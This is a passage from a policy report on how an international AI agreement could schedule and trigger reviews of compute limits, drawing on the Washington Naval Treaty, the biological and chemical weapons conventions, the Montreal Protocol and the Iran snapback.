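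## Scheduled review and review called by an event

The parties can write a date into the agreement and hold a scheduled review then, whatever has happened in the meantime. But a review called by an event takes place only if a party or a technical body finds that a specified event has occurred.

A scheduled review happens on a set date, so no party has to prove that anything happened to start it. A government that suspects a rival can raise the matter at the meeting without exposing a spy or making a formal accusation. But the date may fall long after an unexpected development, or when nothing has changed. A review called by an event can bring the parties together in time, but they must first agree that the event happened, and a party that expects to lose from the review has a reason to deny it.

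### The Washington Naval Treaty

The naval treaty that the United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan signed in Washington on 6 February 1922 provided for both kinds of review. It allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of replacement battleships each, and Japan 315,000 (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

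Article XXI let any party call a conference if, "in the opinion of that Power", a change of circumstances materially affected its naval security. All parties then had to meet, but they could amend the treaty only by mutual agreement. The same article required the United States to arrange a conference on "possible technical and scientific developments" as soon as possible after the treaty had been in force for eight years. Article XXIII called for another conference within a year of any party's notice to terminate the treaty.

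| What led to a conference | When it was due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A party thought changed circumstances affected its naval security | When that party asked | No party appears to have asked |
| Eight years in force | Soon after 17 August 1931 | A conference in London in January 1930 took its place |
| A party gave notice of termination | Within a year of the notice, so by 29 December 1935 | A conference opened on 9 December 1935 |

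Writers in 1929 disagreed about when the eight years would end. An April press dispatch in the newspaper archive Papers Past refers to a "1931 Washington Conference", while The Spectator's *The Coming Naval Conference* (1929) gives 1932. The dispatch was right, because the eight years ran from 17 August 1923, when the governments deposited their ratifications and the treaty took effect.

The London conference met about nineteen months before the scheduled one, which it was intended to replace, according to The Spectator. The American reply to the invitation said the London conference would "anticipate problems under Article XXI", according to Papers Past's *Will Unite Powers in Discussion upon Naval Problems*. The British invitation, held by the National Library of New Zealand, proposed building fewer replacement battleships. The resulting treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty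 for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, postponed the replacements until after 1936.

The governments met early mainly because their navies were competing to build cruisers, not because of new technology. The 1922 treaty had limited the size of each cruiser but not the number of cruisers, and a conference on the problem, called by President Calvin Coolidge in Geneva in 1927, had failed. So the problem became urgent years before the scheduled review, and the governments dealt with it outside both procedures in Article XXI. Governments that want to meet can do so at any time, so a review clause matters most when one of them does not want to.

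It is harder to explain why nobody used the right to call a conference, since a party needed only its own opinion. Japan had grounds to use it in 1934, when it objected to its lower tonnage. After preliminary talks in London it gave notice of termination instead, which the United States received on 29 December, according to the State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State* (1934). One likely reason is the default outcome. If a conference under Article XXI had failed, Japan would have kept the limits it disliked, whereas its notice ended the treaty for everyone on 31 December 1936. (Finke places the notice at the end of a 24-year period, but the treaty lasted less than fifteen years from signature.)

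A dispatch from Atherton, an American diplomat in London, shows that Britain cited Article XXIII when it invited the other parties to the conference the article required. The State Department's *London Naval Conference, 1935* records that the conference opened on 9 December 1935, twenty days before the deadline. The clause had brought the parties together on time but couldn't make them agree, and Japan walked out in January.

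The treaty allowed for changes in one immature technology without requiring a conference. Parties normally could not replace a battleship until it was twenty years old, but the treaty classed all existing aircraft carriers as "experimental" and let parties replace them at any age. An AI agreement could likewise class its first capability tests as experimental and let a technical panel replace them without an amendment.

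### How much can change between reviews

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that the length of task AI systems can complete was doubling roughly every four months. If the doubling time is d months, the length grows over m months by a factor of:

2^(m/d)

The table applies this to four review intervals. It also shows two other doubling times from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which are 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days (six and a half months) since 2019.

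| Time between reviews | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.1 times | 2.8 times | 1.9 times |
| 1 year | 17 times | 8 times | 3.6 times |
| 3 years | About 5,100 times | 512 times | 48 times |
| 5 years | About 1.5 million times | About 33,000 times | 640 times |

The choice of doubling time hardly matters over a six-month interval, but over five years the highest result is more than two thousand times the lowest. Negotiators who choose a long interval therefore accept much greater uncertainty about what they will face at the end of it.

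Four months is a reasonable middle figure for the doubling time. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives 4.2 months for a stricter version of METR's measure, which uses the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. At a four-month doubling time, a 20% reduction equals only about five weeks of progress.

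A bigger problem is that nobody can now check the trend at the frontier, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. If a model could handle 16-hour tasks when an agreement was signed, the four-month trend would take it to 128 hours after a year, or about three working weeks. After three years it could handle tasks 512 times as long as at signing, or about four working years, and after five years more than 250 working years. Nobody could test the last figure, and the trend could easily break long before then. A model that completes tasks 512 times as long is not 512 times as dangerous. The calculation is useful mainly for comparing review intervals, and it suggests that three years is too long to leave an AI limit unexamined.

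The date from which the review period runs also matters. The Washington treaty's eight years began when it entered into force, eighteen months after signature. If they had begun at signature, the scheduled conference would have been due in February 1930, almost exactly when the London conference met. If task length doubles every four months, it grows a further 23-fold during an eighteen-month delay in ratification. An AI agreement should count the review period from signature or name a calendar date for the review.

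### The MIRI draft and the EU's AI Act

The MIRI draft requires its Executive Council to hold a review conference three years after entry into force and every three years after that, with all parties invited. Scher and colleagues chose a shorter interval than the five years usual in weapons conventions because AI changes quickly, and they acknowledge that even three years may be too long.

The conference has little power of its own, because only the Executive Council can adopt amendments, and it must do so by consensus. Other parties may send the Council recommendations, which it must consider but need not adopt. The draft gives these parties no right to demand an early conference.

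Concerns about a party's conduct go through a much faster procedure. The accused party has 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to answer it, after which the Executive Council can take up the matter. A government may use this procedure for an "ambiguous situation" as well as a suspected breach, but the Council can impose the listed measures only if it finds a violation. In the opening example, the laboratory stayed within the limit, so a complaint would bring a quick explanation and probably nothing more.

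The draft relies on its Technical Body to adjust the limits between conferences. Parties must update their registers of large chip groups at least every 90 days, but no similar schedule applies to capability tests, which the Technical Body "may" require. Drafters could require test results with each register update, which would give the parties new evidence twelve times between conferences.

Article 112 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets different review intervals for different parts of the law. The European Commission must consider once a year whether to change the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it must report on matters such as whether the law needs new high-risk categories or better supervision. It must also evaluate the whole Act by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that.

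Only the yearly check comes close to keeping up with AI, since a four-year interval allows for twelve doublings, a factor of about 4,100. An evaluation also doesn't change the law by itself. If an amendment is needed, the Commission has to propose it, and Parliament and the Council then have to pass it. The original Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption. However, the Commission can change the compute threshold without waiting for an evaluation, so the long intervals apply mainly to the law's structure. A treaty could similarly review its numbers and tests often, and its voting rules and membership less often.

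### Why uncertain states choose short agreements

*Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, models how uncertainty affects the length of agreements between states. In the model, states know that an agreement will produce joint gains but not how those gains will be divided. They learn this from experience and can then renegotiate the division. The more uncertain they are at the start, the more they benefit from limiting the agreement's duration and planning a renegotiation.

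In the model, noise is any variation in results that the agreement did not cause. When there is a lot of noise, the parties learn little from a few years of experience, so a planned renegotiation is worth less.

Suppose that a compute limit sets state A back 2 units more per quarter than state B, but that other events typically move the difference up or down by 2 units each quarter. After four quarters, the average difference would be about two standard errors from zero, the usual threshold for concluding that A is losing. If other events typically move the difference by 4 units, reaching that threshold takes sixteen quarters. AI may well be in the second situation, because export controls, investment booms and new methods all affect who gains. But after four years, the AI systems that produced the early data would be long out of date.

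Koremenos tests the model with a case study of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1968 its parties were unsure how the treaty would divide burdens and benefits among them, and they agreed to an initial term of 25 years, after which a conference would decide whether to extend it. In 1995, having seen how the treaty worked, they extended it indefinitely. This is only one case, so it cannot establish a general pattern.

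*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) considers shocks that states can't control and may not be able to foresee. An end date serves as insurance against these shocks, since a state that suffers a bad one won't be bound forever. Koremenos tested this on a random sample of agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. States were more likely to choose a limited duration when they faced more uncertainty and were more averse to risk, and less likely when renegotiation was costly.

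These findings support short terms for an AI agreement, but they concern what states choose and don't show that agreements with end dates work better. The sample also contains only agreements that states managed to conclude. An end date also has a different default from a scheduled review, because the agreement lapses if the parties don't extend it, whereas the old terms continue if the parties fail to agree at a review.

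That difference is serious for a compute limit. Finke points out that developers who expected the limit to expire could spend the last months preparing to expand, and opponents of renewal could organise around the date. The American and Russian governments extended New START, their nuclear arms treaty, for five years in February 2021, two days before it would have expired. Drafters can avoid this risk and still benefit from learning by scheduling frequent reviews and keeping the limit in force between them.

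### Combining a date with an event

An agreement can schedule a review and let an event bring it forward. Suppose that a surprise is equally likely at any time between scheduled reviews, and that an event trigger that catches it brings the parties together two months later. The table shows how long they wait on average with no trigger, with one that catches 80% of surprises, like the loose trigger described earlier, and with one that catches only 40% because developers have learned to avoid it.

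| Time between scheduled reviews | Schedule alone | With a trigger that catches 80% | With a trigger that catches 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 30 months | 7.6 months | 18.8 months |
| 3 years | 18 months | 5.2 months | 11.6 months |
| 1 year | 6 months | 2.7 months | 4.3 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 1.9 months | 2.5 months |

A short review schedule limits the delay if the trigger relies on a bad indicator. With a good trigger, a three-year schedule produces a slightly shorter average wait than an annual schedule without one. But if developers learn to avoid the trigger, the parties wait almost a year under the three-year schedule, while under the annual one they still meet within about four months.

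The combined clause could read as follows:

> The parties shall hold a review every twelve months from the date of signature. If the technical panel finds that the length of tasks AI systems can complete has grown more than eightfold since the last scheduled review, or that it can no longer measure that length reliably, the parties shall meet within 30 days. An early meeting does not replace the next scheduled review.

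A four-month doubling time produces eightfold growth in a year, so growth at the expected rate would not bring the meeting forward. With a doubling time of 89 days, the panel would call the parties together after about nine months. The condition about measurement would already be met with METR's present tasks, giving the parties a reason to pay for harder tests. Under the last sentence, a government could not call a harmless early meeting to postpone an awkward one.

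Another arrangement is a standing body that meets so often that nobody has to call a meeting. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, meet every year and must assess its controls at least every four years. They tightened the controls in 1990 and 1992. When meetings are frequent, raising a suspicion is less of an accusation, because the body would have met anyway. But officials who meet every month may lack the authority to change anything important, so the body needs a right to refer matters to ministers.

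The parties can also shorten the interval as their indicators rise faster. If they are willing to let task length grow by a factor of G between reviews, the interval should be:

d × log₂(G)

For a fourfold increase, this is twice the doubling time. The parties would meet every thirteen months if the doubling time were 196 days, every eight months if it were four months, and about every six months if it were 89 days. Since estimates of d are noisy and governments would argue over them, the agreement should set a maximum interval, perhaps a year, and apply the shortest interval whenever the panel can't produce an estimate. The formula can adjust only to a trend, so the parties would still need an event trigger to bring the meeting forward after a sudden jump.

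### Whether frequent reviews weaken commitment

Frequent reviews can weaken commitment because, as Hart and Moore warned, a government has less reason to invest under terms that may soon be reopened. Developers may also keep staff and chips ready in case a review raises the limit.

How much scheduled reviews discourage long-term investment depends on what they can undo. Suppose that moving a country's chips into monitored buildings costs 10 units and brings a benefit of 3 units a year for as long as other countries do the same. Over five years without a review, the benefit is 15, so the move is worthwhile. If a review at the end of each year has a 30% chance of ending the monitoring, the expected benefit falls to 8.3 and the government won't move its chips. If the chance is 10%, the expected benefit is 12.3 and the move is still worthwhile. Yearly reviews are therefore compatible with long-term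 investment if they can change the compute limit but are unlikely to end the monitoring.

Besides keeping the list of permitted changes short, drafters can make the limit harder to loosen than to tighten. Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus in the Executive Council protects their draft against short-term pressure to relax the thresholds. But the same rule lets one founder block a lasting reduction, so it would be better to require consensus only for loosening.

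A long interval between reviews doesn't guarantee commitment, because a government that cannot change terms it finds intolerable may leave. But reviews won't keep a party in an agreement if it rejects the central bargain. Japan took part in the London conference of 1930 and the talks of 1934, and still ended the Washington treaty because the others would not agree to let it have an equal fleet.

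## Science and technology review in the biological and chemical weapons conventions

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) took effect in 1975 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in 1997. Biology and chemistry have changed greatly since then. Both treaties require their members to consider new science at review conferences about every five years. A newly invented biological or chemical weapon is illegal even before the next conference, because the treaties define banned weapons by their purpose rather than by a list of substances.

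### The general purpose criterion

Article I of the BWC bans biological agents and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The CWC similarly treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Diplomats call this rule the general purpose criterion. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that the treaty prohibits purposes for which a technology might be used, not the technology itself. The CWC therefore already bans making weapons from nerve agents that have not yet been invented.

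The CWC also lists chemicals in three schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check, not what is banned. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules and covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or as ingredients for them. A state that made an unlisted chemical as a weapon would break the treaty, but the inspectors might never find out.

A ban based on purpose provides no way to check whether states are obeying it, and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has never had inspectors. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme, which Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

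The general purpose criterion also leaves room for arguments about purposes. The CWC permits some uses of toxic chemicals for law enforcement but does not define "law enforcement". In October 2002, Russian forces ended a hostage siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in a sedative aerosol, which killed more than 120 hostages. The following year, the treaty's scientific advisers reported that a reasonably safe chemical of this type was unlikely to exist, according to CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019). Several governments were still preparing a decision in 2019. The members did not vote until December 2021, eighteen years after the scientists' advice, to declare that using such aerosols is not legitimate law enforcement.

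### Whether an AI agreement could ban purposes

In the opening example, a ban on purposes might not have covered the laboratory, which could have trained its model to help engineers repair power grid software. With chemical weapons, quantity is often evidence of purpose, since nobody needs tonnes of a nerve agent for research. But a single copy of an AI model can find flaws for both engineers and attackers. A ban on purposes would also miss a developer that meant well but built a system it could not control.

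The BWC's phrase about methods of production is more useful. An AI agreement could ban any model able to attack a power grid without human help, "whatever its size, design or training compute". That ban would have covered the laboratory's model even though the training run stayed within the compute limit, so its government could not have replied that nobody had broken the agreement. Like a CWC schedule, the compute threshold would then help inspectors decide where to look first, but it would not define everything that is illegal.

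Such a ban would be harder to obey than the chemical one, because chemists usually know what they are trying to make, whereas AI developers cannot confidently predict a model's abilities before training it and could break the ban by accident. The agreement would have to state what an honest developer must do next, such as lock up the model and report it within a day, and reserve penalties for those who hide a model or keep using it. With broad wording, the parties would rely less on a trigger, but they would still need one because they would have to test what the model can do.

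### Reviewing the Biological Weapons Convention

Article XII of the BWC called for a review conference five years after the treaty took effect, or earlier if a majority of the parties requested one. The conference had to take account of relevant scientific and technological developments. The parties have continued to hold these conferences, which have repeatedly confirmed that Article I covers new developments in biology.

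The conferences decide by consensus, so one state can block anything more ambitious. They can also be late. A United Nations document records a decision to hold the Ninth Review Conference by 2021, but delays during the COVID-19 pandemic pushed it to the end of 2022, six years after the Eighth.

The BWC has no standing scientific body to prepare these reviews. Delegates rely mainly on outside experts, a small support office, and papers that governments choose to submit. On 20 August 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory were due to brief delegates in Geneva on AI and biological risk. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed the briefing as a 45-minute side event before that day's formal session. In the formal talks that day, negotiators agreed that working groups of a proposed scientific body "may be established for a specific time".

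### Four years of talks about a scientific body

The Ninth Review Conference created a working group to strengthen the BWC and asked it to recommend a mechanism for reviewing science and technology. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) reproduces the mandate, which gave the group fifteen meeting days a year from 2023 to 2026 and required consensus. The conference urged the group to finish before the end of 2025 if possible, but the group did not.

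The main design question is who should sit on the scientific body. A small group of experts can study a subject in detail, but governments without a member on it may distrust its advice. If every state can take part, the body may be more widely accepted, but its scientific discussions can turn into diplomatic negotiations. The current proposal combines an open body for all states with a smaller reporting committee, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. Speakers at a UNIDIR event in August agreed that the mechanism should be strictly advisory. They also thought recording experts' disagreements could be more useful than forcing a common view.

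In February 2024, IAP, a network of scientific academies, tried out a small advisory group by bringing together 38 experts from 32 countries in Trieste to discuss AI and biosecurity as if they were advising the BWC. The group recommended continuous monitoring of AI. The trial showed that experts from many countries could work together on the subject, but it did not show whether governments would accept the group's advice.

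CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) is Richard Guthrie's daily account of the August talks. Guthrie, who has covered the treaty's meetings for two decades, reports that the vast majority of delegations broadly supported the draft's direction, but that Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. Ministers from the two countries had met a week earlier and agreed to cooperate more closely in several forums, including the BWC.

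The United States was also an obstacle, along with Russia and Iran. It alone refused a compromise on geographical and gender balance in choosing experts. It also objected to letting donors other than member states finance the planned programme of help for poorer countries. That programme affects the scientific body because delegates treat the two as a pair, and even reordered paragraphs so the two texts would match.

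Progress had also been slow earlier in the year. In February, Russia called the discussions only a "first reading" of the text, a description the Chair firmly rejected, according to CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026). An automatic United Nations transcript of one session shows that the Chair got agreement on a paragraph only by leaving the words "by consensus" for later. In August, he set aside the question of where the new bodies should need consensus.

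By the end of the August session, negotiators had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft report. They agreed that the scientific body would report to states every year and give each review conference a five-year collection of its findings. But under the working group's procedure, no paragraph is binding until everyone accepts the whole document, so disagreement over the remaining 6.5% could prevent the rest from taking effect.

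As of early December 2026, the working group had one session left, which the United Nations' *Session Program* lists for 7–11 December. The parties' annual meeting the following week was due to choose dates for the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. The Chair wanted that conference to be able to put the recommendations into effect immediately, because the next chance might be the Eleventh, in 2032. Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process could collapse without an agreement. Guthrie heard individual delegates discuss whether another forum might be better, and suggested the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons.

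The Biological Weapons Convention needs scientific advice because biology changes faster than its members can negotiate, but creating a body to provide that advice has taken four years. An AI agreement should set up its scientific panel in the original text, when states that want the agreement still have a reason to compromise.

### Scientific advice on chemical weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the CWC, already has a Scientific Advisory Board. Its 25 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The board also works through temporary groups that each study one subject. In 2025 it had one on AI and another on chemical forensics (OPCW, 2025).

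The board's advice on AI developed slowly. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the final report of the AI group, traces it to 2012, when the board noted the growth of databases on biologically active chemicals. In 2018 the board gave AI and related fields a section of its report to the Fourth Review Conference and recommended further assessment. In 2023 it advised the Fifth Review Conference that the OPCW should closely monitor AI-assisted chemistry.

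Neither conference agreed on a final document, mainly because of disputes over chemical weapons use in Syria and elsewhere. These disputes were unrelated to AI but competed with the board's advice for attention. But the OPCW's Director-General could act on part of that advice without a conference, and announced the AI group in July 2024. The group had fifteen members from fourteen countries, began work in January 2025, and published its report in March 2026.

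The AI group found that chemists already use AI to plan how to make molecules and predict their properties, including toxicity. The same tools could reduce the time and expertise needed to design a chemical weapon. Automated laboratories could also reduce the need for practical experience, especially if people can operate them remotely. This might remove some of the signs inspectors now look for.

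The group also recommended using AI to search for new ways of making known chemical weapons, particularly from ingredients not on the schedules. If the OPCW can find such routes, an attacker might find them too. Such a discovery would not affect the general purpose criterion, but it would make the schedules less useful for inspection, much as an efficiency gain weakens a compute threshold.

The report makes sixteen recommendations, including that the OPCW develop a list of signs of AI misuse, such as unusual questions on chemical planning platforms or anonymous access for sensitive requests. It also recommends using AI to process states' declarations, with people checking the results, and hiring data scientists. The group concluded that a one-off study would not be enough and recommended continued monitoring.

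Governments could accept all sixteen recommendations without changing a schedule or taking on a new legal duty. The signs of misuse could serve as indicators, but the report attaches no trigger to them. These limits may have been sensible for a group whose task was to assess a technology.

### How Novichoks got onto the list

The largest change to the schedules began with an attack on 4 March 2018, when somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed by the Soviet Union. In June, a couple in nearby Amesbury found a perfume bottle containing the poison, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement.

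Novichoks were not on any schedule. As an ordinary amendment, the change would have needed a special conference in which no state voted against it, and then ratification by every state that had voted for it. Article XV of the CWC provides a simpler procedure for technical changes to the annexes, including all changes to the lists of chemicals:

1. A member state proposes a change, and the Director-General has 60 days to evaluate it.
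2. The Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend accepting or rejecting it.
3. If no state objects within another 90 days, the recommendation becomes final.
4. If a state objects, all the members decide at their next conference.
5. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies the members, unless they choose another period.

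Canada, the Netherlands and the United States made the first proposal, and Russia followed with its own. The dates come mainly from the recitals of two 2019 OPCW documents, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* and *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals*.

| Date | Step | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | Attack in Salisbury | None for making a proposal |
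| 16 October 2018 | Three states propose adding two families of Novichoks | |
| 29 November 2018 | Russia proposes five additions of its own | |
| 14 December 2018 | Director-General evaluates the three states' proposal | 60 days; took 59 |
| 14 January 2019 | Executive Council recommends it | 90 days; took 90 |
| 25 February 2019 | Council does not recommend Russia's proposals | 90 days; took 88 |
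| April 2019 | Russia objects to the recommendation of January | 90 days |
| September 2019 | Russia drops its most disputed addition | |
| 27 November 2019 | Members adopt both proposals by consensus | Next conference |
| 7 June 2020 | Changes take effect | 180 days after notice |

The final vote on the changes to the Chemical Weapons Convention took seconds. No state had to ratify them, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019). But the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) lists 5 February 2021 as the date they took effect for Canada, one of the countries that had proposed them.

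The process took 27 months from the attack, and more than seven of those passed before any state made a proposal. The Director-General had asked the Scientific Advisory Board to collect information on new nerve agents, and the board reportedly found no peaceful uses for Novichoks. But it could not start the procedure, because only a member state can propose a change.

Without Russia's objection, the first proposal could have become final in mid-April 2019 and taken effect around 11 October. The objection delayed it by about eight months, but Russia could not have blocked it indefinitely, because the CWC allows members to decide such questions by a two-thirds vote when consensus fails. Costanzi and Koblentz report that Russia wanted to merge the proposals, the three sponsors refused, and Russia then dropped the part that other states would not support. The prospect of losing a vote probably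 made this compromise easier.

Western governments knew of Novichoks by the 1990s, long before the 2018 attack, but kept them out of the CWC negotiations to protect their intelligence sources and avoid drawing attention to the chemicals. A former Soviet chemist published their structures about a decade before the attack. The Scientific Advisory Board mentioned Novichoks in its report for the Third Review Conference, but said it had too little information to comment on their existence or properties. Scientific advisers can do little about a secret programme if governments withhold what they know, and an AI panel would have the same problem with a laboratory's unreleased model.

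The long delay also gave states time to avoid the new rules, which do not require a state to declare a facility it dismantled before they took effect. In April 2018 Russia announced that it would demolish the research centre at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, Novichoks had originated. Russia had a plausible reason, since it had finished destroying its declared chemical weapons. But if it completed the demolition before June 2020, it would never have to declare the site under the new rules. Under an AI agreement, a developer could similarly finish a training run in the months before a lower limit took effect.

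Costanzi and Koblentz point out that the updated list still had gaps, since one new entry covers only a single Novichok instead of its whole chemical family, and another family is missing. Using any of these chemicals as a weapon is illegal under the general purpose criterion, so a gap in the list weakens inspection without making the weapon lawful. A treaty that relied only on a compute threshold would have no general prohibition to cover what the threshold missed. Over 27 months, the compute needed for a dangerous capability would fall to about a twelfth if algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, and to about one five-hundredth if it grew sixteenfold every year.

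### The Montreal Protocol's adjustments

The parties to the Montreal Protocol of 1987 have changed their obligations much more often. They regularly assess the protocol's controls on ozone-damaging substances, now using reports from three expert panels that cover the science of the ozone layer, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The parties can act on a report at their next annual meeting.

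The parties can change the controls by adjustment or amendment. An adjustment tightens the limits on a substance already in the treaty or changes their timing. The parties try to agree on adjustments by consensus, but as a last resort they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing countries and the other parties. An adjustment binds every party and normally takes effect six months after official notice, without ratification. Adding a new substance requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

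The first use of adjustments shows how quickly they can work. The original treaty required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. In 1989 the first expert panels reported that these cuts would not be enough and that industry could replace most of the chemicals. The parties decided in 1990 to end the use of CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

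Amendments have taken longer. In October 2016 the parties agreed to add hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs in refrigerators but warm the climate. The amendment took effect in January 2019 for the states that had ratified it, and the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

This distinction would suit an AI agreement. Parties could agree in advance that they can lower a compute threshold without ratification, but still require ratification for a new type of restriction, such as a limit on inference. The drafters would need to list the likely subjects at the start, because an adjustment can't cover a subject that the treaty leaves out.

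The Montreal Protocol's scientists can also measure CFCs in the air without permission from the country that produces them. In 2018, researchers used air measurements to show that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, which suggested unreported production. AI experts have no comparable way to find out what a laboratory has trained on its own computers.

### When advice changes an obligation

| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Ozone layer |
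|---|---|---|---|
| Standing scientific advice | None yet | Board of 25 experts | Three panels |
| Main technical controls | No list of agents | Schedules of chemicals | Limits on listed substances |
| If consensus fails | No decision | Two-thirds vote | Two-thirds vote with majorities of both groups |
| Ratification of technical changes | No such procedure | Not needed | Not needed for listed substances |
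| Result | No scientific body after four years of talks | Novichoks added in 2019 | Several rounds of tighter controls |

A scientific board alone was not enough to change obligations, as the OPCW's long record of advice on AI shows. Advice had more effect when it led to a specific change in a list or number and went to a body that could adopt the change without unanimous consent. The CWC's deadlines also helped. The Council used all 90 days it had for the first proposal, which suggests it might have taken longer without a limit.

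Cost is another explanation for the two successes. Controlling Novichoks cost industry almost nothing because they have no known peaceful use. In the case of CFCs, manufacturers were already finding substitutes. A lower compute limit would prevent laboratories from building models that might earn a lot of money, so governments would have much stronger reasons to dispute the science, and a good review procedure could not remove those reasons.

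A procedure could still prevent a single government from stopping a change through delay. An AI agreement could adapt the CWC's rules as follows, with invented time limits:

> The scientific panel or any party may propose a lower compute threshold. The panel shall publish its evidence within 14 days. The new threshold takes effect 30 days later unless a party objects. If a party objects, the parties shall vote within a further 15 days, and a two-thirds majority decides.

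Unlike the OPCW's board, this panel could make a proposal itself. A decision would take at most 59 days, whereas the CWC's procedure can take 360 days even when nobody objects. Over 59 days, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by about 16% if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, and by about 36% if it grew sixteenfold each year.

The voting rule is the least realistic part of this clause. If only the United States and China were members, each would still have a veto. With more members, the others could outvote either of them, and neither is likely to accept being outvoted on a limit on its most valuable technology. They might accept the rule for small reductions in the limit, such as up to half in any one year, if larger ones still needed their consent. But if efficiency rose sixteenfold a year, halving the limit would offset only three months of progress.

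## What happens once a trigger is met

Governments resist unfavourable findings, as they resist being outvoted on a compute limit, because of how much they could lose. A government may accept a finding that leads only to a meeting, even if it has some doubts, but it will challenge the test, the testers and the rules of evidence if the finding stops a large training run.

The more an unfavourable finding would cost a laboratory, the more reason it has to spend money on preventing one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lawyers and hired experts could reduce the chance of such a finding from 60% to 40%. The laboratory should be willing to pay them up to a fifth of what the finding would cost it. That is $200,000 if the finding leads to $1 million in meetings and paperwork. If the finding ends a project worth $500 million, it is $100 million, probably more than the technical panel's whole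 budget. A party that hopes a finding will release it from the limit has the same motive to spend money on obtaining one.

Dividing the response into stages lowers the stakes of each finding, but only if each stage requires its own decision. If a notice automatically led to a shutdown 30% of the time, the laboratory would expect the notice to cost it $150 million on average and would fight it accordingly.

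### A ladder of responses

The table lists seven responses, from the least disruptive to the most. The times are suggestions for an AI agreement.

| Response | What changes | Evidence needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The other parties learn of a suspicion | One credible report | Hours |
| Consultation | The parties question each other | A written suspicion with reasons | 1 week |
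| Technical review | The panel tests a model or inspects a site | Enough to show what to examine | 2 to 6 weeks |
| Interim measures | A developer pauses work on one model or method | One alarming test result | Start within days, end within 2 months |
| Adjusted limits | Everyone trains under a new limit | A result the panel has repeated | 1 to 3 months |
| Limited suspension | A party may exceed one limit for a fixed time | A finding that the danger is probably real | 2 to 3 months |
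| Withdrawal | A party leaves | A statement of reasons, or proof for a faster exit | 4 to 12 months |

The parties do not have to follow the escalation steps in order. If a model is about to be released, an interim measure may have to come before any consultation.

Under the error-cost rule, a single alarm can justify an interim measure, which adds a restriction, such as a month-long pause on a release. A suspension, which removes a restriction, needs much stronger evidence because its effects are harder to undo.

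### The Iran snapback

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions through Resolution 2231. Any participant in the deal could bring the sanctions back through a procedure known as snapback. Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution regarding the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025) describes the steps:

1. A participant that sees "significant non-performance" takes its complaint to the deal's own dispute procedure, which has up to 35 days to resolve it.
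2. If that fails, the participant notifies the Security Council, and a 30-day clock starts.
3. If no member proposes a resolution to continue the sanctions relief within ten days, the Council's president must propose one.
4. If the Council has not adopted such a resolution by the end of the 30 days, the old sanctions return.

The vote was on whether to continue the sanctions relief, so a veto by the United States, Britain or France would bring the sanctions back. Russia or China could have vetoed a resolution to impose sanctions, but neither could use its veto to stop them from returning this way. The complaining state also judged for itself whether the breach was significant.

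Britain, France and Germany notified the Council on 28 August 2025. They said Iran's stock of enriched uranium was more than 40 times the agreed limit. Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October, so a notice sent after 18 September would have left too little time for the 30-day period to end.

The three governments had offered to extend the resolution if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. In September, Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed on new inspection procedures. But the agreement set no deadlines for Iran, and nobody could have verified before the 30 days ended that Iran was carrying it out.

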